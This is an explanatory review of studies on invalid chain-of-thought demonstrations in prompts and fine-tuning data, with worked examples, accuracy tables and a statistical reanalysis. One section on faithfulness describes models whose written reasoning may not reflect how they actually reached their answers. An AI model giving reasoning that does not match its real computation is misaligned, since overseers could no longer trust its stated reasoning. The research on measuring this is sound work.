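# Invalid chain-of-thought demonstrations: what the studies found and what they show about model reasoning

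## Worked examples for language models, and what makes one invalid

In research on large language models, an invalid chain-of-thought demonstration is a worked example whose written steps do not lead to the answer to its question. Since 2022, several groups have deliberately built such examples and put them in models' prompts or training data. The models' accuracy on new questions fell less than most people would have guessed. Researchers now cite these results in a dispute over whether the steps a model writes before its answer are genuine reasoning. Judging how much the results bear on that dispute requires knowing how models use worked examples.

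A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A user can therefore show the model a task by putting a few questions with their answers in the prompt, followed by a new question for the model to answer. The examples don't change the model itself and have no effect on the next conversation. When the examples contain only questions and answers, researchers call this standard prompting. In the problem used from here on, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the question is how much money she has left. A standard demonstration consists of that question and the answer, 8.

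Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the working to each demonstration. Their bagel demonstration first finds the price of the bagels, 5 × 3 = 15 dollars, then subtracts, 23 − 15 = 8, and then gives the answer. The steps before the answer are the trace. After eight such demonstrations, a large model writes its own trace for the new question before answering it. On GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. Models with well under 100 billion parameters gained nothing and tended to write fluent traces that made no sense.

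Two variants tried by Wei and colleagues suggest that writing steps helps only when the steps have content and come before the answer. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave it extra text with no content. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. Both did about as well as standard prompting. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical reason why steps help. A model can do only a fixed depth of computation for each token, but if it writes down a partial result, it can build on that result for as many steps as the problem needs. For example, once it has written 15, it can easily subtract that from 23.

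A model works out its answer to a new question in the trace it writes for that question. Demonstrations affect that trace only indirectly, so their steps don't necessarily have to be correct.

The other way to supply worked examples is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a chosen set of them. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the examples more probable, and the effect remains when the model no longer sees the examples. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary fine-tuning as using pairs of problem and solution, and the newer kind as using triples of problem, trace and solution. If another model wrote the traces, the procedure is a form of distillation. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, distilled long traces from stronger models into a mid-sized one. Their hardest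 mathematics test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students with 30 problems a year.

A flawed example in a prompt is only input, whereas fine-tuning on it pushes the model towards writing similar text, flaws included. A result from one setting therefore may not hold in the other. Even good demonstrations don't always help. Newer reasoning models write long traces without any examples, and *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes cases in which such models copied steps, and even conclusions, from a sound demonstration that merely resembled the new question.

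### Spoiling the bagel problem

The suspicion that examples need not be correct came from simpler tasks. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones on classification and multiple-choice tasks, and performance dropped by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models. They concluded that the examples helped mainly by showing the range of possible labels, the kind of text and the format, though none of the examples contained a reasoning trace.

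A demonstration with a reasoning trace has more parts than one with only a label, so it can be wrong in more ways. Here are the valid bagel trace and three corrupted versions of it.

| Version | Steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The bagels cost 5 × 3 = 15 dollars. That leaves 23 − 15 = 9 − 1 = 8. | 8 |
| Wrong final answer | The bagels cost 5 × 3 = 15 dollars. That leaves 23 − 15 = 9. | 9 |
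| Unsound steps, right answer | Olivia earned 23 − 5 = 18 dollars. Then 18 / 3 = 6, and 6 + 2 = 8. | 8 |
| Another problem's trace | George took in $48. Seven cars at $6 each brought 7 × 6 = 42. The rest is 48 − 42 = 6. | 6 |

The valid version is slightly roundabout because it goes through 9 − 1, but every step is correct. The wrong-answer version omits the − 1 and ends at 9. It still demonstrates a good method, because a reader who copied the approach and avoided the slip would solve the next problem.

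The other two spoiled versions are slightly reworded from prompts by Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. In the version with unsound steps, every equation is true, but the trace subtracts bagels from dollars, calls the result earnings, and introduces an unexplained 2 to reach 8. George's trace is sound, but it answers a question about George instead of the one asked.

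George's trace also includes its own answer, 6, which is wrong for Olivia's question. Other researchers swap the trace but keep the right answer, as Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) did in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* when they trained small models from scratch on artificial school arithmetic problems.

The best-known studies used different kinds of invalid demonstration. Wang and colleagues relied mainly on unsound steps and tested irrelevant traces separately. Seven of their eight arithmetic examples with unsound steps still end in the right answer, and the eighth gives 37 instead of 33. Li and colleagues trained on traces with wrong final answers, and also on traces whose digits had been replaced with random ones. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, altered components of the demonstrations such as numbers and entities, although Wang and colleagues object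 that most of the altered traces were still correct because the questions had changed to match. A model that copes well with wrong final answers may cope badly with other kinds of invalid demonstration.

### Accuracy, validity and faithfulness

When a model gets a new problem after seeing a spoiled bagel demonstration, we can ask three separate questions about its response. The first is whether the model finds the right answer as often as it would have after a sound demonstration. The second is whether the trace it writes is valid, meaning that the steps are correct and lead to the answer. The third is whether the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation by which the model reached its answer. Discussions of these experiments often treat the three questions as one, but counting right answers only answers the first.

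Two experiments show that models can answer accurately with or without valid reasoning steps. When Wang and colleagues prompted models with unsound steps, accuracy held up fairly well. The models did not imitate those steps, and they reached almost all their correct answers by valid reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues trained some models on traces swapped in from other problems, using problems whose every step a program can check. Those models still answered 82% of problems correctly at the difficulty they had trained on, but none of their traces was valid, because the traces named quantities from other problems.

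Valid examples do not guarantee valid traces either. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which a model had reached the right answer on GSM8K. They found that 48 were correct and two had reached the answer by coincidence, though this is a small sample from one model. Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model only on valid traces, for problems of up to 15 operations, and tested it on longer ones. At 23 operations, 31.6% of its right answers came with an invalid trace. Just over half of those traces had no fault in form or arithmetic and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantities, much as the bagel trace does when it computes 23 − 5. Some of this may be an effect of the test, which uses arithmetic modulo 23. Only 23 answers are possible, and a model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time, so lucky answers are more likely than on GSM8K.

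Faithfulness is harder to determine than validity. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats a trace as faithful when information passes from the prompt through the trace to the answer. A trace is unfaithful when the information bypasses it and goes directly from prompt to answer, even if the trace looks plausible. Suppose the bagel problem is now the question the model has to answer. The trace 5 × 3 = 15 and 23 − 15 = 8 is valid but unfaithful if the question alone had already fixed the model's answer as 8. If the model instead writes 5 × 3 = 16, subtracts, and answers 7 because of that mistake, the trace is faithful but invalid.

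Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes with it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already run a similar test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They inserted a mistake into a model's own trace, let the model continue from there, and measured how often the final answer changed. If 15 becomes 16 in the bagel trace, the answer should become 7. If it stays at 8, the model may not have relied on the trace, or it may have corrected the mistake in a later step.

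The experiments with invalid demonstrations alter an example about one question, then let the model write its own trace for another. Because they do not directly alter that trace, accuracy could remain stable whether the model's answer depends on the trace completely or not at all. Checking every step does not distinguish between these possibilities either. Puduppully and colleagues could check every step, but they state that they did not measure faithfulness.

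### How much is "barely"?

Even the question about accuracy has more than one answer, because there is more than one way to express a loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 20% with standard prompting, 50% with valid demonstrations and 44% with invalid ones. One measure is accuracy retained, the score with invalid demonstrations divided by the score with valid ones:

44 / 50 = 88%

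Another is gain retained, the share of the improvement over the baseline that survives:

(44 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 24 / 30 = 80%

Accuracy retained and gain retained are close here because the baseline is low. If the baseline were 45 and the other scores stayed the same, accuracy retained would still be 88%, but gain retained would be (44 − 45) / (50 − 45), or −20%. Reporting only the 88% would hide the fact that the invalid demonstrations did worse than no traces.

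In the experiment with swapped traces, Puduppully and colleagues report 81.7% accuracy at familiar difficulty after training on swapped traces and 100% after training on valid ones, so accuracy retained is about 82%. But a model trained to answer without a trace scored 87.6%, which makes gain retained about −48%. Swapped traces kept none of the benefit of valid ones and lowered accuracy below that of training without traces, though the model still answered most problems correctly.

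Published figures use both measures, so they are not directly comparable. When Wang and colleagues write that invalid reasoning achieves "over 80-90% of the performance", they mean accuracy retained. Min and colleagues give some of their results as gain retained. In three of their set-ups, prompts whose labels were all wrong kept 92%, 97% and 100% of the improvement over a prompt with no examples.

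Gain retained is usually the better guide to whether sound reasoning in the examples matters, because it excludes what the model could do anyway. But it depends on the baseline, which may be a prompt without traces, a prompt without examples, or the model before fine-tuning. It also becomes erratic when the gain is small or the test is short. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each one changes the score by less than 0.1 percentage points. On one year's AIME, each problem is worth 3.3 points, so two more wrong answers lower the score by almost seven.

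## Invalid examples in the prompt: Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) and Wang et al. (2023)

The two best-known prompt studies corrupted the arithmetic demonstrations that Wei and colleagues had written. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh changed only one part of each demonstration, while Wang and colleagues replaced nearly all the reasoning.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh divide a demonstration into symbols, patterns and text. Symbols are the items the model has to reason about, which in arithmetic are the numbers. Patterns are the structures that combine them, such as the equation 23 − 15 = 8. Text is the remaining wording, which explains, for example, who had the dollars and what happened to them. The researchers changed one component at a time, held the other two fixed, and measured how far accuracy fell on the same test questions. The main results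 come from PaLM-62B, a Google model with 62 billion parameters.

Replacing the numbers in the examples with Greek letters lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K only from 27.37% to 25.70%, and replacing them with decimals such as 5.5 toys raised it slightly, to 28.20%. Wang and colleagues' objection applies here because the questions were changed too, so a trace about 5.5 toys correctly answered a question about 5.5 toys. The model coped with odd symbols, but the examples contained no invalid reasoning.

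The objection does not apply to the prompt with wrong equations, because its questions were unchanged. Its bagel trace has 5 × 3 = 29 and 23 − 15 = 18, then gives the answer as 8. All eight demonstrations contain similar errors and still end in the right answer. Here is how wrong patterns affected PaLM-62B on the study's four tasks.

| Task | No traces | Valid traces | Wrong patterns | Gain retained |
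|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.11% | 27.37% | 24.39% | 83% |
| Working out dates | 31.61% | 45.18% | 44.84% | 97% |
| Sorting digits | 46.0% | 60.6% | 64.8% | 129% |
| Sports plausibility | 71.08% | 93.67% | 46.02% | −111% |

The model kept most of the benefit on GSM8K, but the errors were mild. The corrupted bagel trace still has the right operations in the right order, and its second step uses the correct 15 instead of the 29 from the first step.

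The results were very different on the sports task, in which the model judges whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. A valid trace gives the player's sport and the sport the action belongs to, and answers yes if they match. The corrupted traces assigned both the player and the action to a wrong sport, so Murray, a basketball player, was described as a soccer player. Accuracy fell to 46.02%, far below the score without traces and slightly below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no at random.

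Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh (2023) kept these scores in the peer-reviewed version, *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?*, but drew a more careful conclusion from them. The preprint's abstract had called factual patterns "practically immaterial". In the published version, they argued that accuracy matters to the extent that the model needs it to work out what the task is. A word problem with a wrong equation is still obviously a word problem, but the sports questions don't make it obvious that the model should compare two sports, so misleading examples can obscure the task. This explanation fits all four tasks, but that is a small number, and Madaan et al. proposed it after seeing the results.

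Some changes to the traces reduced PaLM-62B's accuracy on GSM8K more than wrong equations did, even though they left the arithmetic correct. Putting the traces in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("With 5 toys, Shawn started") reduced accuracy to 23.22%. Renaming the people and objects, so that a question about Shawn's toys was paired with a trace about Teddy's cookies, reduced it to 16.60%, which preserved only 38% of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting.

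### Leah's chocolates

Wang and colleagues, whose 2022 preprint appeared at ACL in July 2023, wanted demonstrations with almost no valid reasoning. They kept the opening steps that restate the question and rewrote the rest by hand.

Wang et al. (2023) split a trace into bridging objects and language templates. Bridging objects are what the model must get right to reach the answer. In arithmetic these are numbers and equations, and in factual questions they are people and things. Language templates are the words around them. In "they had 74 − 35 = 39 pieces left", the equation is the bridging object and the rest is the template.

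In one demonstration, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and together they eat 35. The question is how many are left. The table gives slightly shortened versions of the valid trace and three corrupted ones.

| Version | Steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Together the sisters had 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates. They ate 35 of them, which leaves 74 − 35 = 39. | 39 |
| Unsound steps | Her sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. After eating 35, since 10 + 35 = 45, they had 45 − 6 = 39. | 39 |
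| No coherence | After eating 32 + 42 = 74, they had 32 left. Leah had 74 − 35 = 39 and her sister had 35. So in total they had 42. | 39 |
| No relevance | Patricia's hair is 29 inches long. She wants to donate 19 and keep 31, so she needs 19 + 31 = 50 and must grow 50 − 29 = 21 more. | 21 |

The version with unsound steps starts with a true statement that doesn't help answer the question. It then adds the number of chocolates eaten to the difference between the sisters' amounts, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. The other unsound arithmetic traces are similar, and all but one of the eight end in the right answer.

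This invalid trace still has two properties that Wang and colleagues call relevance and coherence. A trace is relevant if it uses the numbers and subject matter of its own question, and coherent if its steps come in a workable order, with nothing used before it has appeared. To test whether these properties mattered, they went back to the valid traces and removed one property at a time. They removed relevance by substituting random numbers and wording from other problems, and coherence by shuffling the equations and phrases.

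They tested four models on 800 GSM8K problems. The main one was text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters.

| Model | No traces | Valid | Unsound steps | No coherence | No relevance | Gain retained with unsound steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4% | 48.5% | 39.5% | 23.1% | 11.0% | 73% |
| PaLM | 15.0% | 37.0% | 31.8% | 24.1% | 16.4% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2% | 54.5% | 51.5% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 92% |
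| Flan-PaLM | 21.8% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 64.2% | 64.5% | 101% |

Unsound steps left text-davinci-002 with 81% of its accuracy and 73% of its gain. Incoherent traces left it with 23% of the gain, and irrelevant ones made it do worse than no traces at all. All three corrupted versions of Leah's trace are invalid, since none derives 39 from the question. The claim that invalid demonstrations do little harm therefore holds for only one of the three kinds in this study.

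The irrelevant traces also end in wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of irrelevance. In a narrower test, where only the wording was irrelevant and the numbers and answers stayed correct, text-davinci-002 scored 32.8%, so irrelevance lowers accuracy even when the answers are correct. For irrelevant numbers (27.5%), the design can't separate the effect of irrelevance from that of wrong answers.

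Wang and colleagues also used Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require combining several facts. The unsound trace for a question about which of two men lived longer mentions an essay by one and the other's last match for Wales, then ends with the wrong man. Two of the four unsound demonstrations for this task end in wrong answers. With these demonstrations, text-davinci-002 scored 39.4, compared with 45.2 with valid traces and 20.6 without any, on a scale that gives credit for partly correct answers. It therefore kept 76% of the gain from valid traces. Something besides the right answers at the end of the arithmetic examples also seems to keep accuracy up.

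The model copied some flaws in the demonstrations but not others. After irrelevant demonstrations, 15 of the 20 traces the researchers read were also irrelevant, with recurring topics such as cats and dogs. After demonstrations with shuffled wording, 14 of 20 were out of order. After demonstrations with unsound steps, however, the model's traces looked just like those it wrote after valid ones, possibly because the unsound demonstrations go wrong in eight different ways and so give it no common rule to imitate.

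Another explanation, from Wang and colleagues, is that the models had already learned to reason about such problems in pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and the demonstrations mainly showed them what the output should look like. Their strongest evidence is Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained directly on arithmetic problems with traces. None of the corruptions moved its GSM8K score by more than two points. The newer text-davinci-003 also lost less to unsound steps than text-davinci-002 did. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on four models, and nobody measured their prior knowledge independently. PaLM did worst of the four with valid demonstrations, yet it kept slightly more of its gain than text-davinci-002.

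Wang and colleagues point out that the same explanation also implies a weakness in the models. If we treat the unsound demonstrations as instructions to reason unsoundly, the models failed to do what the examples showed. A model that falls back on what it already knows may also ignore examples that the user needs it to follow.

### Is the difference just chance?

Since a model can reach a right answer by luck, Wang and colleagues also checked how many of the necessary intermediate numbers appeared in its traces. After unsound demonstrations, text-davinci-002 still wrote mostly sound steps. Its traces included 39.8% of the necessary numbers, compared with 43.9% after valid demonstrations, so the share was 91% as high. In a sample of 20 traces per prompt, whenever an intermediate number was correct, the words around it were correct too.

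They then compared the model's errors on 20 problems it solved only with the valid prompt and 20 it solved only with the unsound prompt. The mix of errors was similar in the two groups. Calculation errors made up 20% of each. Missing steps made up 35% of the errors under the unsound prompt and 25% under the valid one, a difference of two problems. They concluded that there was "a low chance for any systematic difference" between the two prompts.

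This may be right if it means that the models make the same kinds of mistakes, though 20 problems a side could easily hide a moderate difference. But Wang and colleagues' own figures contradict the claim that the prompts work equally well. On 196 of the 800 problems, only one of the two prompts led to the right answer. It was the unsound prompt on 62 of these, which they present as evidence that validity has no strong connection with performance, but it was the valid prompt on the other 134.

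McNemar's test is made for this situation. It ignores the problems on which both prompts succeeded or both failed, and asks whether the disagreements lean to one side more than chance would explain. If the prompts were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, and each prompt would win about 98, with a standard deviation of 7. The valid prompt's 134 wins are more than five standard deviations above that. The test statistic is

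χ² = (134 − 62)² / (134 + 62) = 5184 / 196 ≈ 26

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and a value of 26 or more would arise by chance less than once in a million times. The surplus of 72 wins corresponds to the nine-point gap between 48.5% and 39.5%.

Almost any change to a prompt turns some right answers into wrong ones and vice versa, so disagreement on its own means little. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on GSM8K with eight examples and with none. The model got 92 problems wrong only without examples and 91 wrong only with them. Two equally good prompts should produce a nearly even split like this one, and a split of 134 to 62 is far from even.

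The test compares only one set of unsound demonstrations with one set of valid ones, and other hand-written sets might give a wider or narrower gap. On Bamboogle the disagreements split 14 to 6, which could well be chance. For text-davinci-003 the gap on GSM8K is 24 problems. If the prompts disagreed about as often as they did for text-davinci-002, χ² would be about 2.9, too low to rule out chance. So the unsound steps did harm text-davinci-002's performance, but the harm to text-davinci-003's may have been close to zero.

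### Harder tasks, newer models and more examples

Critics faulted these studies for using few tasks, and easy ones. In response, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, used BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. They wrote three demonstrations for each task that reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. One demonstration simplifies a logical expression on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives.

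OpenAI's Codex, a model trained heavily on program code, scored slightly lower on average with invalid demonstrations than with valid ones, but higher than with prompts that had no reasoning traces. The ranking of the three prompts varied considerably from task to task. While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in the standard demonstrations for three of the tasks, and the people who wrote those demonstrations confirmed the mistakes. One demonstration changes −41 to −61 halfway through a multiplication but still gives the product as 123, the correct value for −41 × −3. Some of the published scores for "valid" prompts therefore came from prompts that were partly invalid.

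Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) found that wrong steps in demonstrations can sharply reduce accuracy, in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* They built a benchmark of 26,391 questions and inserted wrong steps between the correct steps of each demonstration, leaving the questions and final answers unchanged. Each demonstration therefore still contained a complete valid derivation. One task was addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and 6 + 7 is written as 14. GPT-3.5 scored 46.4% on this task with clean demonstrations and 13.1% on average with wrong steps. In the hardest version, where 6 of the 14 steps were wrong, it scored 6.0%.

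These traces are less wrong than the one about Leah's chocolates, but they lowered accuracy far more. Prior knowledge could explain this, since a model sees much less base-9 addition than ordinary arithmetic in training, and some of the inserted steps are base-10 sums that may lead it to add in base 10. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. On a task of translating commands into sequences of actions, GPT-3.5 scored only 32.7% with clean demonstrations, yet wrong steps lowered that by only 6.7 percentage points, to 26.0%. Zhou and colleagues found losses between 2.2 and 40.4 percentage points across their tasks and levels of difficulty, so no single figure describes how robust the model is.

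Newer systems replaced all of these models long ago, and even good examples may do little for stronger models. Cheng and colleagues tested open models, most of them from 2024 and many from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, on GSM8K and on harder competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box. Examples at first appeared to help on GSM8K because the scoring software took the last number in the output as the answer, and so misread many boxed answers that models gave without examples. Once the researchers fixed this, the strong models usually did as well or better without examples. The examples had mostly taught them the format that the software expected.

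Shuffling the words of the examples or replacing them with a meaningless placeholder also made little difference to the Qwen2.5 models' performance in most settings. Weaker and older models, such as Llama-2-7B, still gained from good examples. The strong models gained little even from good examples, so the small effect of corrupting the examples is weak evidence about the value of valid reasoning in a prompt.

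The effect of flawed demonstrations also depends on how many the prompt contains. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters increasing numbers of them. Some demonstrations had false steps and a right answer; in arithmetic, for instance, the researchers swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division. Others had correct steps and a wrong answer. With four or five demonstrations, neither flaw made much difference, which agrees with the earlier studies. With 40, either flaw cut accuracy roughly in half on GSM8K and on questions about dates.

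Yang and colleagues explain that the model relies on what it learned in training when it has only a few examples, and gives the examples more weight as their number grows. Their false steps are also easier to learn from than the unsound traces about Leah or Olivia, because every arithmetic example breaks the rules in the same way. On a third task, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it, false steps had little effect even in large numbers. False answers made accuracy collapse, because the only possible answers are yes and no and the models learned to swap them.

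## Flawed traces as training data: Li et al. (2025)

Li et al. (2025) found that fine-tuning on some kinds of flawed trace lowered the model's score by only a few points, while other kinds left it worse than before training. Flawed examples should do more harm in fine-tuning than in a prompt. A model that sees the unsound steps about Leah's chocolates in a prompt can fall back on what it already knows, but fine-tuning gives it less chance to do so and uses thousands of examples instead of eight.

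### The alterations and their scores

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a student model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 4,618 traces from a teacher model, QwQ-32B-Preview. The student is an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. The teacher was an early reasoning model with very long traces, in which it tries an approach, checks it and often starts again. The traces used for training were on hard mathematics problems, and all ended in the right answer. After fine-tuning, the student's average response to an AIME problem grew from about 800 tokens to more than 13,000.

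They then trained fresh copies of the student on altered data. They collected one set of about the same number of traces in which the teacher had reached a wrong answer. In other sets, they replaced a share of the digits with random ones, or deleted sentences containing words such as "wait" and "but". They also had another language model cut each correct trace into steps, and then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems. These last three alterations did not change the written solution that follows the teacher's reasoning in each example.

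The averages below cover AIME 2024, an easier competition called AMC 2023, and two larger collections, MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

| Training data | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 16.7% | – |
| Correct traces | 66.3% | 40.0% | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | 30.0% | 73% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% | 30.0% | 64% |
| All digits random | 2.7% | 0.0% | −424% |
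| Reasoning keywords removed | 63.0% | 33.3% | 72% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 23.3% | 16% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% | 13.3% | −38% |
| All steps from other problems | 44.5% | 10.0% | −79% |

Li and colleagues mistakenly print the untrained model's average as 56.7%. Its four scores (84.8, 16.7, 67.5 and 47.6) average 54.2, the figure they use elsewhere. With the printed 56.7, training on wrong answers would preserve only two thirds of the gain, and training with 70% random digits only 55%. The share of accuracy retained with wrong answers is 95% whichever average is used.

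Most of the 3.2-point loss from wrong answers comes from three AIME problems. The student solved nine of the 30 instead of 12, and each problem is worth 0.8 points in the average. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, and versions that should score about the same differ by as much. For example, removing 20% of the keyword sentences gave an average of 62.3%, while removing 50% gave 65.9%. It is therefore unclear whether wrong answers did any harm. The losses from altering every step range from 10 to 22 points, which is too much to attribute to chance on a few problems, though they also come from a single student model.

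### Disordered examples, disordered traces

The students copied the disorder in their examples, much as models did when the demonstrations in a prompt were shuffled. The student trained on shuffled steps began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. It also referred to calculations it had never made. Its responses to AIME problems averaged 18,000 tokens and contained more reasoning keywords than those of the student trained on correct traces, so long responses with many such keywords were not enough to raise accuracy.

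The student model trained on steps from other problems wrote steps that made sense individually but did not connect. For example, it would write a "Case 2" without a Case 1, or introduce a different approach before trying any.

Deleting every step leaves a correct, explained solution, so these examples are short rather than invalid. After training on them, the student wrote about 600 tokens per AIME problem and scored below its untrained level. Li and colleagues also trained the student on short solutions from a public dataset, which lowered its average to 43.8%. Long traces with wrong answers were much better training material than short correct solutions. Length may therefore have caused the damage from deletion, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, but it can't explain the damage from shuffling.

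### Structure or content?

The preprint's subtitle is "Structure, not content, is what matters!" Li and colleagues use "content" to mean what is inside a step, such as numbers, keywords and the final answer. They use "structure" to mean how steps build on, check and revise one another to form a coherent whole. The experiments do not separate the two as neatly as the subtitle suggests.

A trace with a wrong final answer may be sound in nearly every step. The bagel trace that ends at 9 uses the right method and makes one mistake, and a trace thousands of tokens long can contain far more sound steps. A model trained on such traces is therefore trained mostly on correct content.

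Shuffling, on the other hand, arguably damages the content as well as the order of the steps. The step 23 − 15 makes sense only after 5 × 3 = 15 has established what the 15 is, and such dependence between steps is what makes a derivation valid. Inserting steps from other problems also changes the subject matter, for instance when a step about counting combinations appears in a geometry solution. One can therefore read the results in almost the opposite way, as showing that the student model's performance fell when the alterations destroyed the reasoning and largely held when they left most of it intact.

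The comparison also depends on how much of each trace was altered. When Li and colleagues shuffled or deleted only a third of the steps, the average was 62.3%, and when they replaced a third with steps from other problems, it was 63.7%. These scores are close to the 63.1% for traces with wrong answers and slightly above the 62.0% for traces with 70% of their digits randomized. Randomizing every digit gave the lowest score, and that changed the content but kept the order of the steps and all the backtracking.

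The way training works could plausibly explain why the score collapses between 70% and 100% random digits, although Li and colleagues don't offer an explanation. At 70%, a digit is left alone with probability 0.3 and randomly replaced by the same digit with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The right digit therefore appears 37% of the time, and each of the nine wrong digits 7% of the time. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would still assign the right digit the highest probability. At 100%, all ten digits are equally likely, so the model learns to write numbers at random. This calculation ignores how one corrupted number can affect later steps, but it suggests that the student could recover a good deal of correct arithmetic from the 70% data. If so, its high score doesn't show that correct arithmetic is unimportant.

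The peer-reviewed version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), makes a more modest claim. It drops the subtitle and the preprint's statement that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The abstract now says that training on incorrect content still brings significant gains, which is what the table shows. But this version omits the collapse in performance when all digits are random, the study's strongest evidence that content matters.

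### Wrong answers from a capable teacher

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, repeated the wrong-answer experiment on several student models, with much less noise. They sampled 3,000 mathematics problems, had the model Qwen3-4B attempt each one 16 times, and sorted the 48,000 traces into 22,222 with right final answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They fine-tuned each student on one set or the other and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks, averaging over 16 attempts per problem. Here are the results with the standard training method.

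| Student | Untrained | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 79% |

Across these students and a second training method that puts less weight on improbable tokens, training on the wrong traces produced 97.7% of the accuracy and 94.7% of the gain that training on the correct traces did. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, the average scores from the two sets of traces were within about a point of each other.

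Both sets come from the same pool of problems, but Yu and colleagues did not match them problem by problem. Problems that the teacher always solved appear only in the right set, and those it never solved appear only in the wrong set. The wrong set is therefore larger and leans towards harder problems, which might offset some of the harm from the errors. Li and colleagues don't say whether their two sets covered the same problems. The difficulty of the problems doesn't seem to matter much here, though. When Yu and colleagues trained two larger students only on problems that those students could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts, the students improved about as much as they did with a random selection.

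Li et al. take that result as evidence for what they call the behavioral hypothesis: distillation mainly teaches a model a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and keeping up a long derivation, which the model applies to knowledge it already has. They also tested student models on the same problems used for training. After training on wrong answers, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on those problems rose by 21.5 points to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on right answers. If the model had memorized the wrong answers, its accuracy should have dropped.

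Li and colleagues also have evidence that their student model could already reach many of the right answers before fine-tuning. Training it on correct traces helped about as much as letting the untrained model make between two and 16 attempts and keeping the best.

The hypothesis is plausible, but the wrong traces test it only weakly because they are nearly right. Yu and colleagues give an example about the product 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004. The trace correctly uses the fact that almost everything cancels, but it starts the product one term too late and gets 503/2 instead of 502. A student could learn much correct mathematics from this, as well as a way of working through problems. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their set contains many such near-misses and that their conclusion applies best to local errors.

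Part of the gain may also have little to do with reasoning. Three of the four students are base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, and they can learn to finish a solution and state an answer from wrong traces as well as from right ones. The Llama model, the only student with instruction training, kept the smallest share of its gain in the table, though it kept 95% with the second training method.

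### Better than human solutions?

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared wrong-answer traces with correct solutions written by people. The teacher was Gemma-2-27B-IT, a Google model, and the students were smaller models. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B answered 29% of the test questions correctly after training on human solutions, 40% after training on traces with wrong answers, and 38% after training on traces with right answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 39%, 59% and 58%. Wrong-answer traces also beat human solutions on the programming test MBPP and, by a small margin, on competition mathematics.

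This does not mean that mistakes help a student, because human and machine solutions also differ in style. Chandra and colleagues argue that a student learns more easily from text that resembles its own. When they had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics, Gemma-2-2B's score on competition problems rose from 17% to 20%, and Gemma-2-9B's rose from 30% to 37%.

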